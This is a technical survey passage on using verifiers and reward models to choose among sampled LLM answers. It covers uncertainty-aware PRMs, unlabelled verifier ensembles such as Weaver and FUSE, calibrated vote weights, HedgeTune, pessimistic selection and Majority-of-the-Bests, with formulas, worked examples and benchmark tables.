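*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) changes how the PRM is trained. Getting 1 success in 2 continuations or 8 in 16 gives the same label of 0.5, although the second is much stronger evidence. This PRM learns from the counts and outputs a beta distribution, with a mean $\mu$ that serves as the score and a concentration $\kappa$ that measures its reliability. With the usual definition of concentration, a score of 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.20 when $\kappa=4$ and 0.05 when $\kappa=100$. A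 system can then spend more computation on questions where the scores are uncertain.

Qiao and colleagues argue that a beta distribution of this kind captures the PRM's own uncertainty but not the uncertainty that arises when the generator changes. Their alternative, BayesianPRM, adjusts a distribution over possible scores to account for both and uses its mean as the score. It gave more accurate step scores on multimodal reasoning benchmarks. All these estimates still come from a trained model, which can be wrong with high confidence on material unlike its training data.

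### Isolated answers and disagreeing verifiers

When almost no other sample reaches the top-scored answer, the verifier may have picked a rare mistake. Checking this takes no extra computation once the system has counted the votes. An isolated answer is more suspicious when the generator is more likely to solve the question. If each of 32 samples is right with probability 0.4, the chance that exactly one is right is less than two in a million, so an isolated answer is almost certainly wrong. If the probability is 0.03, that chance rises to 37%, and an isolated answer may well be correct even though the vote would miss it.

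A developer can also track how often the verifier chooses an answer that few other samples share. A rise could mean that the verifier is failing, but harder questions also cause a rise, even with a good verifier, because they make the generator's answers vary more. The check also misses cases where the verifier chooses a wrong answer that many samples share.

A second verifier provides a partly independent check but requires another scoring pass. If the two verifiers choose different answers, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement does not show which. The check misses mistakes that both verifiers accept. Disagreement between models can also signal a harder domain. When Liu had two models solve each question, they disagreed on 3% of GSM8K, 11% of MATH-500 and 70% of GPQA.

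### Inferring accuracy from patterns of agreement

With three or more verifiers, disagreement can show which one is failing. Let verifier $i$ accept or reject each response, and let $d_i$ be the share of correct responses it accepts minus the share of wrong ones. A verifier that accepts both equally often has $d_i=0$. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent once we know whether a response is correct, the covariance between two verifiers' verdicts is

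$$C_{ij}=p(1-p)\,d_i\,d_j$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are correct. The covariances can be computed without labels, and three of them are enough to find each $d_i$ up to its sign:

$$d_1^2=\frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{p(1-p)\,C_{23}}$$

Suppose 40% of responses are correct. Verifier 1 accepts 90% of the correct responses and 20% of the wrong ones, verifier 2 accepts 80% and 30%, and verifier 3, after a shift, accepts 60% and 55%. The covariances are $C_{12}=0.084$, $C_{13}=0.0084$ and $C_{23}=0.006$, and the formula recovers the differences between each verifier's two acceptance rates, which are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.05. Verifier 3's verdicts barely vary with those of the other two, which shows that it is nearly useless. But with 100 responses, each covariance has a standard error of about 0.025, so detecting small differences requires more responses or data from many questions.

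The result depends heavily on the verifiers' errors being independent. If an exact copy of verifier 3 replaces verifier 2, the two copies always agree, so their covariance is 0.245. The formula then makes the nearly random verifier 3 look perfect, with an estimate of $d=1.01$, and the good verifier 1 look useless, with an estimate of 0.03. Real verifiers built on the same base model or similar data may also make the same mistakes, even though they are not exact copies.

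*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called Weaver. Weaver first converts the scores of up to 33 reward models and language-model judges into accept-or-reject verdicts and discards low-quality verifiers. It estimates $p$ from a labelled sample of 1% of the questions, typically five to ten. For every pair of verifiers, it then counts how often both accept, both reject or they disagree. It searches for the acceptance rates that best reproduce these counts, assuming the verifiers' mistakes are independent. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to combine the verdicts on each response into a probability that the response is correct, and returns the response with the highest probability.

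With 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver averaged 87.7% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for the majority vote. Some of its settings may be hard to reproduce in deployment. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explored, for example, grouping questions by the observed share of correct responses, which a deployed system could not know without labels.

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) needs no labelled sample and makes a weaker independence assumption. It assumes that any three verifiers make independent mistakes, and that more than half of the verifiers are better than chance on the question. It first chooses a threshold for each verifier so that the independence assumption fits as well as possible. If the assumption holds, the joint covariance of three verifiers divided by the covariance of the first two depends only on the third verifier. The assumption is therefore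 false if this ratio varies with the choice of the first two, but a constant ratio does not prove that it is true.

FUSE then estimates $p$ and the acceptance rates from the covariances of pairs and triples of verifiers. For each triple, it calculates the probability that each response is correct, then averages these probabilities over all triples. It uses the averages as provisional labels to fit a logistic regression on the original scores, and returns the response that the regression rates most likely to be correct.

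The adjustments matter because an earlier method that assumed full independence did worse than averaging the verifiers' scores in 7 of 10 settings. The next table gives the accuracy in per cent with 100 responses per question, and Weaver had labels for 5% of the questions.

| Generator and benchmark | Plain vote | Equal average of verifiers | FUSE | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, GPQA | 47.4 | 60.1 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
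| Llama 70B, GPQA Diamond | 49.5 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 70B, MATH-500 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| Llama 70B, MMLU | 84.1 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Llama 70B, MMLU-Pro | 74.4 | 87.0 | 91.4 | 90.2 |
| Llama 8B, GPQA | 30.5 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 47.1 |
| Llama 8B, GPQA Diamond | 32.3 | 38.4 | 42.7 | 46.5 |
| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 83.9 | 74.8 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 72.7 | 81.9 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
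| Llama 8B, MMLU-Pro | 56.4 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 67.2 |

FUSE beat the majority vote by 10.0 to 19.4 points, averaging 13.2. An unweighted average of the verifiers' scores beat the vote by 9.1 points, so about two thirds of FUSE's gain came from having many verifiers and one third from estimating their accuracy. The first row appears to use the same responses as the original Weaver experiment on GPQA Diamond, but Weaver scored 72.1% in that experiment and 66.4% in this one, so Weaver's results depend on details of the setup.

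Labels from the wrong domain can make Weaver less accurate than an equal average of the verifiers. Lee, Ma and colleagues mixed 100 questions from each of the five benchmarks and took labels only from GPQA. With the 8B generator, Weaver scored 58.4%, the equal average 64.2%, and FUSE 65.2%. FUSE can also estimate the verifiers' accuracy separately for each question, so it has no calibration domain that new questions could fall outside.

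Using many verifiers takes a lot of compute. Running all of Weaver's on 100 responses took about 35 exaFLOPs (35 billion billion arithmetic operations) per question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's scores, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy with a small fraction of the compute. But they trained and tested it on the same benchmarks, and Lee, Ma and colleagues warn that any fixed model of this kind is again vulnerable to distribution shift.

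### The circularity of judging by agreement

Measuring how often the verifier agrees with the majority vote is even easier, but it doesn't show whether the verifier is useful. A verifier that always chose the vote's answer would get a perfect score and add nothing. A verifier can improve on the vote only by disagreeing with it on questions where the vote is wrong, and this test would count those disagreements as errors.

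Let the vote be right on a share $v$ of questions and the verifier's choice on a share $r$, and suppose that their errors are independent. If both are wrong, let them give the same wrong answer with probability $c$. They then agree on a share

$$vr+(1-v)(1-r)\,c$$

of questions. This increases with the verifier's accuracy only if $v>c(1-v)$. On yes-or-no questions, $c=1$, so the vote must be right more than half the time. If it is right on 40% of questions, a verifier that is right on 90% agrees with it on 42%, while a coin toss agrees with it on 50%. The better verifier looks worse. When wrong answers scatter widely, $c$ is small and agreement is more informative, but finding out whether that holds in a new domain takes labels. If the verifier and the vote also share mistakes, agreement can be high on wrong answers.

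Weaver and FUSE compare verifiers with one another instead of using the vote as an answer key. But a set of good verifiers and a set that systematically prefers wrong responses can produce the same pattern of agreement, because reversing the sign of every $d_i$ leaves all the pairwise covariances unchanged. FUSE resolves this ambiguity by assuming that most verifiers are better than chance. If most of them shared a misconception about a question, FUSE would estimate high accuracy for those verifiers and treat a better one as worse than chance.

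That assumption is less safe on hard questions. On 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, averaging seven verifiers with equal weights selected a correct response 51.4% of the time, slightly less often than random choice did (52.1%). FUSE reached 54.3%. Some errors also produce no disagreement to analyse. Liu's panel of four models was unanimously wrong on 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions.

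A small amount of evidence from outside the group of models can resolve the circularity, because the only missing information is whether the verifier ranks pairs better or worse than chance. If a verifier ranks 70% of pairs correctly, it has a 95% chance of ranking more than half of 20 independent labelled pairs correctly. This test settles the question for the domain as a whole, but the verifier can still do worse than chance on individual questions where most verifiers share a mistake.

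## Setting the verifier's weight from labelled examples

We can also use the labelled questions that reveal a weak verifier to decide how much its scores should count. The optimal weight of a vote depends on how the scores of correct and wrong solutions are distributed, and on how often the generator is right on that question. Neither is known in advance, so Kuang and colleagues estimate both from a calibration set of solutions, each with its score and a mark for right or wrong. One known answer is enough to mark every candidate for a question, so 100 questions with 32 candidates each give 3,200 marked solutions.

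### From marked solutions to vote weights

Kuang and colleagues estimate the score distributions with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump at each observed score and averages the bumps into a curve. Bumps near 0 or 1 would spill over the ends of the scale, so they first convert each score to $\text{logit}(s)=\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, which can take any value. With bumps of shape $K$ and width $h$, the curve for the set $D_c$ of correct ($c=1$) or wrong ($c=0$) solutions is

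$$\hat f_c(s)=\frac{1}{|D_c|\,h}\sum_{i\in D_c}K\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)-\text{logit}(s_i)}{h}\right)$$

Kuang and colleagues also have to estimate the generator's accuracy on a new question from the scores. They sort the calibration solutions into bins by score and find the share of correct solutions in each bin. They then assign each of the new question's candidates the share for its bin, and average these shares to get the estimate $\hat q$. If half the candidates fall in a bin where 70% of solutions were correct and half in one where 10% were, $\hat q$ is 40%. Finally, they put $\hat f_1$, $\hat f_0$ and $\hat q$ into the formula for the optimal weight in place of the true values.

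They also try two simpler weights with a single adjustable number, $b$:

$$w_{\text{logit}}(s)=\text{logit}(s)-\text{logit}(b),\qquad w_{\text{linear}}(s)=s-b$$

A vote with a score below the zero point $b$ counts against its answer. The value of $b$ is chosen by trying many values and keeping the one whose weighted vote gets the most calibration questions right.

The logit weight has the same form as the optimal weight for perfectly calibrated scores, which is zero at a score of $1/m$ when there are $m$ possible answers. If the verifier's scores are too high by a constant amount on the logit scale, a higher $b$ corrects for it. A tiny $b$ can also remove most of a useless verifier's influence, because it adds the same large constant to every vote's weight. With $b$ at one in a million, a vote scored 0.9 weighs 16.0 and one scored 0.1 weighs 11.6, which is close to equal weighting. The linear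 weight cannot get as close to equal weighting, because the search stops at $b=-1$, where the highest-scored vote still counts twice as much as the lowest.

### Results on 35 generator-verifier pairs

Kuang and colleagues tested five generators with seven PRMs. On MATH they drew 32 solutions per question and fitted the weights on 1,000 questions. On MATH-500 they drew 112 solutions per question and fitted the weights on 100 questions. The test questions were separate from the fitting questions but came from the same dataset. On average, voting with logit weights exceeded the accuracy of voting with raw scores using about 37% of the samples on MATH (roughly 12 solutions instead of 32) and 21% on MATH-500 (roughly 24 instead of 112).

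These savings correspond to modest gains in accuracy, because a raw-score vote hardly improves with the last few dozen samples. The table gives the average percentage accuracy across generators on MATH for five of the PRMs, with all 32 samples.

| PRM | Plain vote | Best-of-32 | Raw scores | Density weights | Linear | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
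| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 63.3 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 65.9 |

The logit weights beat the raw scores by 2.0 points on average here, and by 0.8 points for the same PRMs on MATH-500. With the weakest PRM, Qwen-PRM800K-7B, the logit weights avoided the 4.4-point loss from best-of-N but gained only half a point over the plain vote, because calibration cannot add information that the scores lack.

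The shapes of the fitted curves varied greatly between generator-verifier pairs. The best zero point was above zero for every generator, so votes with low scores counted against their answers. The best zero point differed between generators, but the linear and logit searches found similar zero points for the same generator. This is evidence that the differences come from how well the PRM judges each generator's solutions rather than from the choice of formula.

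The density weights follow the theory most closely but did worse than the two simple formulas, partly because $\hat q$ was off by more than 0.2 on average for most PRMs and partly because the best curve differs from question to question. In a separate comparison, density weights averaged 58.3% over the same five PRMs. Using the true $q$ for each question raised this to 61.8%, using curves fitted to each question raised it to 61.1%, and doing both raised it to 64.5%.

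That last figure overstates what better estimation could achieve, because it relies on the marks of the solutions being compared. If only one of 32 candidates is right and there are five possible answers, the true $q$ makes the generator's term $-2.05$. Each vote then tends to count against its answer, which favours rare answers on questions where the right answer is rare. A deployed system would not know that the right answer is rare. Kuang and colleagues tried to train a model to predict the best curve for each question, but it did not generalise.

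They also replaced the PRM with artificial scores that followed the same two distributions on every question. The density weights then did best, with 57.1% against 55.8% for the logit weights. This supports their explanation that the density weights do worse with the real PRM because of variation between questions, rather than an error in the theory.

### Tuning how strongly the score drives the choice

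Labels can also tune a rule that picks a single candidate. HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, needs only pairs of verifier scores and true quality. It converts the scores to percentiles $u$ and estimates $q(u)$, the average true quality at each percentile. It then looks for the number of candidates at which the quality of best-of-N stops rising, by setting the derivative to zero:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

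A numerical solver finds $N$, which is rounded to a whole number. In an example by Khalaf and colleagues, $q(u)$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$ and scaled to peak at 1, so quality rises with the score until about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the highest score. The expected quality is 0.19 with one candidate and 0.32 with 80. HedgeTune finds the peak between them, which is 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates.

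Changing $N$ adjusts the verifier's weight only coarsely, since even going from one candidate to two changes the selection a great deal. *Soft best-of-N* keeps $N$ fixed and picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the candidate's score. Setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the score, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N. HedgeTune can tune $\lambda$ in the same way.

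Khalaf and colleagues introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which makes the number of candidates random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, generates that many candidates and returns the one with the highest score. The mean can take any positive value, so $\mu$ adjusts the selection smoothly. The chosen candidate's percentile has density $(\mu u+1)e^{\mu(u-1)}$. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. For a given average percentile, Best-of-Poisson's divergence from the generator's own distribution is at most 0.007 above the minimum possible. This result concerns the verifier's score, and Best-of-Poisson does not correct a bad score.

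Khalaf and colleagues tested the tuning on 60,000 generated summaries of one Reddit post, after reversing the highest scores. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned $\lambda$ gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. With reward models trained on another model's preferences, tuning found the peak before quality declined. In a later presentation, they report that tuning also reduced the harm on benchmarks with checkable answers, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

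HedgeTune has a poor fallback for questions with a right answer. When the score is useless or misleading, the best setting is $N=1$ or $\lambda=0$, which returns one random sample. A plain vote over the same candidates is usually better, and in Lee and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Pro it scored seven points higher. HedgeTune does not use agreement between candidates, so a developer has to compare the tuned rule with the vote on labelled questions.

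A developer should also compute the percentiles separately for each question, because high percentiles mostly indicate easy questions when pooled across questions. Best-of-N depends mainly on the top $1/N$ of the scale, so sixteen candidates per question provide very little evidence about what would happen with 200, however many questions have labels.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues propose a rule that limits how far a high score can raise a solution's chance of selection. They call it inference-time pessimism. From a batch of $N$ candidates, it computes a cutoff $c$ such that the weights

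$$v(s)=\max\!\left(0,\frac{s-c}{\beta}\right)$$

average 1. It then draws a second batch and goes through it in order, accepting each candidate with a probability proportional to its weight. The first accepted candidate supplies the answer. If the rule accepts none, it returns one extra sample without checking its score.

The setting $\beta$ controls how cautious the rule is. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average at least 0.1, then with $\beta=0.1$ no weight exceeds 10, so a mistake that makes up 1% of samples can be chosen at most about 10% of the time. Best-of-N has no such limit. In the earlier example, 40% of solutions are right and a deceptive 1% score highest. If the deceptive solutions score 1, the correct ones 0.9 and the rest 0.1, then with large batches and $\beta=0.1$ the cutoff is 0.66 and the rule is right 97% of the time, compared with 37% for best-of-N with 100 candidates.

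Let $p$ be the generator's chance of being right and $\varepsilon$ the root-mean-square error of the verifier's scores. Compared with always returning a correct solution, the guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove limits the shortfall to the order of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt p}+\frac{\beta}{p}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

for every large enough $N$. Unlike the corresponding limit for best-of-N, this one does not grow with $N$. The best $\beta$ is about $\varepsilon\sqrt p$, which reduces the limit to the order of $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$. They also prove that no rule using only samples, their probabilities and the verifier's scores can guarantee a better order in general.

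For questions with a right answer, best-of-N with an ideal $N$ comes within a logarithmic factor of the same guarantee, so pessimism helps mainly by limiting the harm from drawing too many samples. In the paper's GSM8K experiment with the OASST reward model, accuracy under the pessimistic rule did not decline as it did under best-of-N. But $\beta$ still has to be set, and its ideal value depends on $p$ and $\varepsilon$, which are unknown for a new question. A badly chosen $\beta$ can give a weak guarantee at every $N$. With a very large $\beta$, the pessimistic rule amounts to returning a random sample, which is also HedgeTune's fallback.

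### Fitting weights for several models

With several verifiers, labelled examples can show which scores are useful and which merely repeat others. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend HedgeTune's idea to a weighted sum of scores, including the log-probability that the generator assigns to its own solution. They start with all weights at 1 and adjust them by gradient ascent to raise the average correctness of the selected candidates, with a penalty on large weights to keep the rule from becoming too extreme. The weights may be negative, so a score that ranks wrong solutions above correct ones can still help when its ranking is reversed.

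In a simplified model of yes-or-no questions, shared errors limit the gain from combining models. If each model is right 84% of the time, combining four raises accuracy to 98% when their evidence is independent, but only to 90% when it has a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can't raise accuracy above 92%. A poster for *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reports that the calibrated combination improved steadily with more samples and beat best-of-N with various reward models.

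### Using the weights on different material

All these methods fit their settings to past questions, so the settings can be wrong if later questions differ. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the calibration questions come from the same distribution as later ones. Kuang and colleagues also fit and test on the same dataset in their main experiments, but they ran one test across subjects.

In that test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions per question and VersaPRM scored them. The questions came from 11 subject groups in MMLU-Pro, with about 150 per subject. Kuang and colleagues fitted weights on 50 questions from one subject, then applied them either to the remaining questions in that subject or to the other ten subjects. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

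| Rule | Fitted on the same subject | Fitted on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote (no fitting) | 54.6 | 54.4 |
| Best-of-16 (no fitting) | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Raw scores (no fitting) | 57.7 | 57.6 |
| Density weights | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| Linear weights | 58.7 | 57.8 |
| Logit weights | 58.8 | 58.2 |

When the labels came from a different subject, the logit weights' advantage over raw scores fell from 1.1 points to 0.6. The logit weights beat raw scores on average whichever of the 11 subjects supplied the labels, but this is weaker evidence than 11 independent results, because any two of the averages share nine test subjects. Only the logit weights consistently outperformed the baselines in this test, although Kuang and colleagues conclude that their methods did so in general. Density weights did worse than raw scores on average. Linear weights fitted on health questions scored 55.2% on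 the other subjects, against 56.8% for raw scores. No set of transferred weights did worse than the plain majority vote.

This was a mild shift, because VersaPRM had training data from all of these subjects, the generator stayed the same, and all the questions came from one benchmark. The test shows that weights can carry over between subjects the verifier was trained on. It doesn't show what happens when the verifier fails on a new subject, which is when the vote matters most. Weaver did worse than an equal average of its verifiers when its labels came only from GPQA, which is a reason for caution about reusing weights on new subjects.

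If the data shift after calibration, negative weights can make a correct answer lose because it has more votes. Suppose there are four possible answers and the verifier is too optimistic by 2 on the logit scale during calibration. The best zero point, the score below which a vote counts against its answer, is then 0.71. On new material the optimism disappears, so the zero point should be 0.25. Five candidates reach the right answer with scores of 0.5, and one reaches a wrong answer with a score of 0.6. If the zero point is still 0.71, all six votes have negative weights, and the right answer loses to the wrong one because it has five of them.

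| Weights | Right answer, five votes | Wrong answer, one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Logit, correct zero point (0.25) | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Logit, old zero point (0.71) | −4.5 | −0.5 |

The old weights pick the wrong answer, even though the scores are now perfectly calibrated and five of the six candidates are right. Raw scores and a plain vote would both have chosen correctly. If the new material has no labels, setting negative weights to zero prevents them from causing this error, but it also discards evidence against bad answers. In this example, every weight would become zero, so the system would have to use the plain vote.

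### How many labels to collect and when to refit

A set of 100 labelled questions seems too small for a dependable fit, based on the MATH-500 results. Kuang and colleagues repeated the fitting with three random draws of calibration questions and kept the test questions the same, so any variation came from the draw. With 1,000 calibration questions on MATH, the accuracy of the logit weights varied by at most 0.3 points across draws for the generator-verifier pairs with published results. With 100 on MATH-500, it varied by up to 3.5 points. The largest variation occurred with a DeepSeek generator and Skywork-PRM-1.5B, where the logit weights averaged 58.6%, below the 60.3% from raw scores. On MATH, accuracy rose further when they enlarged the calibration set.

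A hundred labelled questions are enough to detect a ten-point loss in accuracy, but not to choose reliably between good settings of the verifier's weight. As a rough calculation, suppose that one setting is right and the other wrong on 6% of questions, and that one is truly two points more accurate. The standard error of the measured difference is 2.4 points with 100 questions, 1.0 with 600 and 0.8 with 1,000. Adding candidates per question helps much less than adding questions, because candidates for the same question share its difficulty.

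When labels are few, a rule with one adjustable number is safer than a pair of fitted curves. The search for $b$ is also subject to the winner's curse, so the best of many values looks better on the calibration questions than it will in use. A developer therefore needs separate labelled questions to check whether the fitted rule beats the vote.

Kuang and colleagues calculate that calibrating on 100 questions saves as much computation as it uses after about 127 user queries, because each query then needs 78.7% less computation. Their calculation leaves out the cost of finding correct answers to the calibration questions, which can be higher than the cost of the computation in a new subject. It also assumes that the fitted weights remain valid over those 127 queries.

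The weights need a new fit when the generator, the verifier or the number of answer options changes. The best curve depends on both the generator and the verifier, and even with perfectly calibrated scores, moving from four options to ten lowers the ideal zero point from 0.25 to 0.10. For HedgeTune, a change in the sampling temperature can also matter, because it changes how often unusual high-scoring mistakes appear. If only the subject has changed, a developer can first label some questions on which the old weights and the plain vote disagree. If the old weights are not clearly more accurate on those questions, the plain vote is safer until there are enough labels for a new fit.

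## Limiting the verifier's weight without labels

Without labels from the new material, a system cannot measure how good the verifier's scores are there, but it can limit the damage from bad scores. Weaver and FUSE do this by comparing many verifiers, but several rules need only one. Each of these single-verifier rules lies between a plain vote and best-of-N and has a setting that moves it towards the vote.

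| Rule | Setting | Same as a plain vote when | Opposite extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-of-the-Bests | Subset size $m$ | $m=1$ | Best-of-N, once $m$ passes about $0.7N$ |
| Hybrid vote | Share of samples that lets the top answer win outright | The share is zero | Best-of-N |
| Reward-frequency vote | Weight $\gamma$ of an answer's average score | $\gamma=0$ | The answer with the highest average score |
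| CRISP | Number of different answers below which sampling stops | The number is so high that sampling always stops after one batch | Several rounds of verifier-guided sampling |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | Trust exponent $\alpha$ | $\alpha=0$ | The best-scored of a few proposals at every step |

Someone still has to choose these settings, and none of the rules chooses them by checking whether the verifier is right.

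### Voting among the winners of small contests

Best-of-N can return a different answer each time it is run, because each run samples new candidates. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often best-of-64 would return the right answer to each of 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. For about 175 of them, the probability was between 10% and 90%. On such a question, a single run can return a wrong answer even if the right answer is the most likely result.

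To estimate the most likely result of picking the highest-scored candidate, Majority-of-the-Bests draws $m$ of the $N$ candidates at random, with replacement, and records the answer of the highest-scored one. It repeats this many times and returns the answer recorded most often. It reuses existing candidates and scores, so it needs no further calls to the generator or the verifier.

A short formula replaces the random draws. The candidate ranked $k$-th from the top wins a draw if the draw contains it and nothing ranked higher. The probability of this is

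$$w_k=\left(\frac{N-k+1}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{N-k}{N}\right)^m$$

An answer's share of the wins is the sum of $w_k$ over its candidates, so the rule is a weighted vote with weights set by rank. With $N=10$ and $m=3$, the weights from first to last rank are 0.271, 0.217, 0.169, 0.127, 0.091, 0.061, 0.037, 0.019, 0.007 and 0.001. Suppose a wrong answer with only one candidate ranks first, the right answer's candidates rank 2nd, 4th, 5th and 6th, and another wrong answer takes the other five places.

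| $m$ | Lone wrong answer | Right answer, four votes | Other wrong answer, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.496 | 0.233 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.421 | 0.170 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.383 | 0.149 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.269 | 0.079 |

At $m=1$ every candidate has the same weight, so the rule is equivalent to self-consistency and the answer with five votes wins. The correct answer wins for $m$ from 2 to 5. When $m$ is 6 or more, the rule returns the same answer as best-of-N.

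Squeezing all the scores into a narrow band changes nothing here, because only their ranks matter. It would push a vote weighted by raw scores towards the plain vote. A small $m$ also limits the influence of any single candidate. In the earlier example, where rare deceptive solutions have the highest scores, one deceptive solution among 100 candidates gets a share of 0.10 at $m=10$, and 40 correct ones together get 0.90.

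If the scores are pure noise, each answer's expected share of the weight equals its share of the votes, so the weighting only makes the count noisier. With 128 candidates and $m=11$, the weighted vote is about as informative as 22 equal votes. Self-consistency improves little after the first few dozen samples, so this loss is usually small.

A wrong answer that is both common and highly scored is more dangerous. Suppose half the samples are right, and 20% share a wrong answer that the verifier scores above everything else. The plain vote picks the right answer. At $m=3$, however, the wrong answer has a share of 0.488, just enough to beat the right one, and at $m=11$ its share is 0.91.

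### Choosing the subset size automatically

A larger $m$ comes closer to the full best-of-N contest but makes the estimated shares less reliable. At $m=N$, the top candidate appears in at least 63% of the draws and wins every draw it appears in, so the count is no guide to what a fresh batch would produce. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about the scores, the estimated shares approach the true ones if $m$ grows with $N$ but $m/N$ goes to zero.

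To choose $m$ for a question, the procedure starts at $N$ and repeatedly multiplies by 0.75. For 128 candidates, this gives 128, 96, 72, 54, 40 and so on. It computes every answer's share at each size and picks the size where the shares differ least from those at the neighbouring size.

This procedure tests whether the estimate is stable, but a faulty verifier can also produce a stable estimate. In the example with the common wrong answer, that answer's share is already above 0.999 at $m=40$ and hardly changes after that, so the procedure would pick the largest $m$ and let the faulty verifier determine the answer entirely. A developer who suspects the verifier should therefore set a small $m$ by hand. In the experiments, setting $m$ to the square root of $N$ worked about as well as the automatic choice.

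### Results for Majority-of-the-Bests

Rakhsha and colleagues tested three generators with two general-purpose outcome reward models, ArmoRM and the smaller GRM. They used 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three generators, with 128 candidates per question and $m$ chosen automatically.

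| Benchmark | Verifier | Plain vote | Best-of-N | Raw-score weighted vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | ArmoRM | 60.0 | 54.8 | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| | GRM | 60.0 | 58.5 | 62.4 | 63.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | ArmoRM | 59.5 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 66.0 |
| | GRM | 59.5 | 62.1 | 60.3 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | ArmoRM | 48.7 | 51.5 | 52.1 | 56.7 |
| | GRM | 48.7 | 50.4 | 53.4 | 57.3 |
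| GSM8K | ArmoRM | 83.0 | 85.7 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| | GRM | 83.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 | 84.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | ArmoRM | 77.1 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| | GRM | 77.1 | 78.8 | 47.0 | 79.1 |

The abstract reports that Majority-of-the-Bests improved on best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations of generator, verifier and benchmark, but the detailed results show 23 gains, two ties and five losses of at most 0.9 points each. Majority-of-the-Bests also beat the plain vote in all 30 combinations, by 0.6 to 14.7 points, whereas best-of-N fell below the vote in 10, by up to 9.1 points.

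The smallest of these gains could be due to chance. The published standard errors are about one point, but they were computed as if four runs on the same 500 questions were independent, so the uncertainty about new questions is larger. The 30 combinations also share questions and candidates.

On CommonsenseQA, with Qwen2.5-3B as the generator and GRM as the verifier, the raw-score weighted vote scored 54.9%, against 76.2% for the plain vote. Best-of-N scored 77.7% with the same candidates and scores, so the verifier's ranking was useful and the scale of its scores must have caused the failure. Rakhsha and colleagues do not explain the failure, but negative scores could explain it, because each extra vote with a negative score lowers an answer's total. Rules based on ranks, such as Majority-of-the-Bests, which scored 77.4%, cannot fail in this way.

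With a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, the raw-score weighted vote beat Majority-of-the-Bests in 5 of 15 combinations, by up to 3.5 points. Using only ranks discards how far apart the scores are, which loses useful information when the verifier gets those distances right.

Returning the most likely winner helps only if that winner is right. Rakhsha and colleagues show this with a true-or-false question on which the generator is right with probability $p$. Right solutions score 1 and wrong ones 0, plus random noise from an exponential distribution with mean $\beta$. As the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

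$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}\,p}{1-p+e^{1/\beta}\,p}$$

and Majority-of-the-Bests is always right if this exceeds one half and always wrong if it falls short. With $p=0.3$ the plain vote is always wrong. At $\beta=1$, best-of-N is right 54% of the time and Majority-of-the-Bests always. At $\beta=2$, best-of-N is still right 41% of the time, but Majority-of-the-Bests never is. Taking a majority makes a slightly good verifier look excellent and a slightly inadequate one look useless.

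### Consulting the verifier only when the vote is weak

A rule can also choose between the plain vote and best-of-N for each question. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) proposes a hybrid vote that returns the most common answer if at least half the samples agree on it. Otherwise, it returns the answer from the solution with the highest PRM score, where a solution's score is the lowest of its step scores. Lowering the threshold below one half makes the rule use the vote more often.

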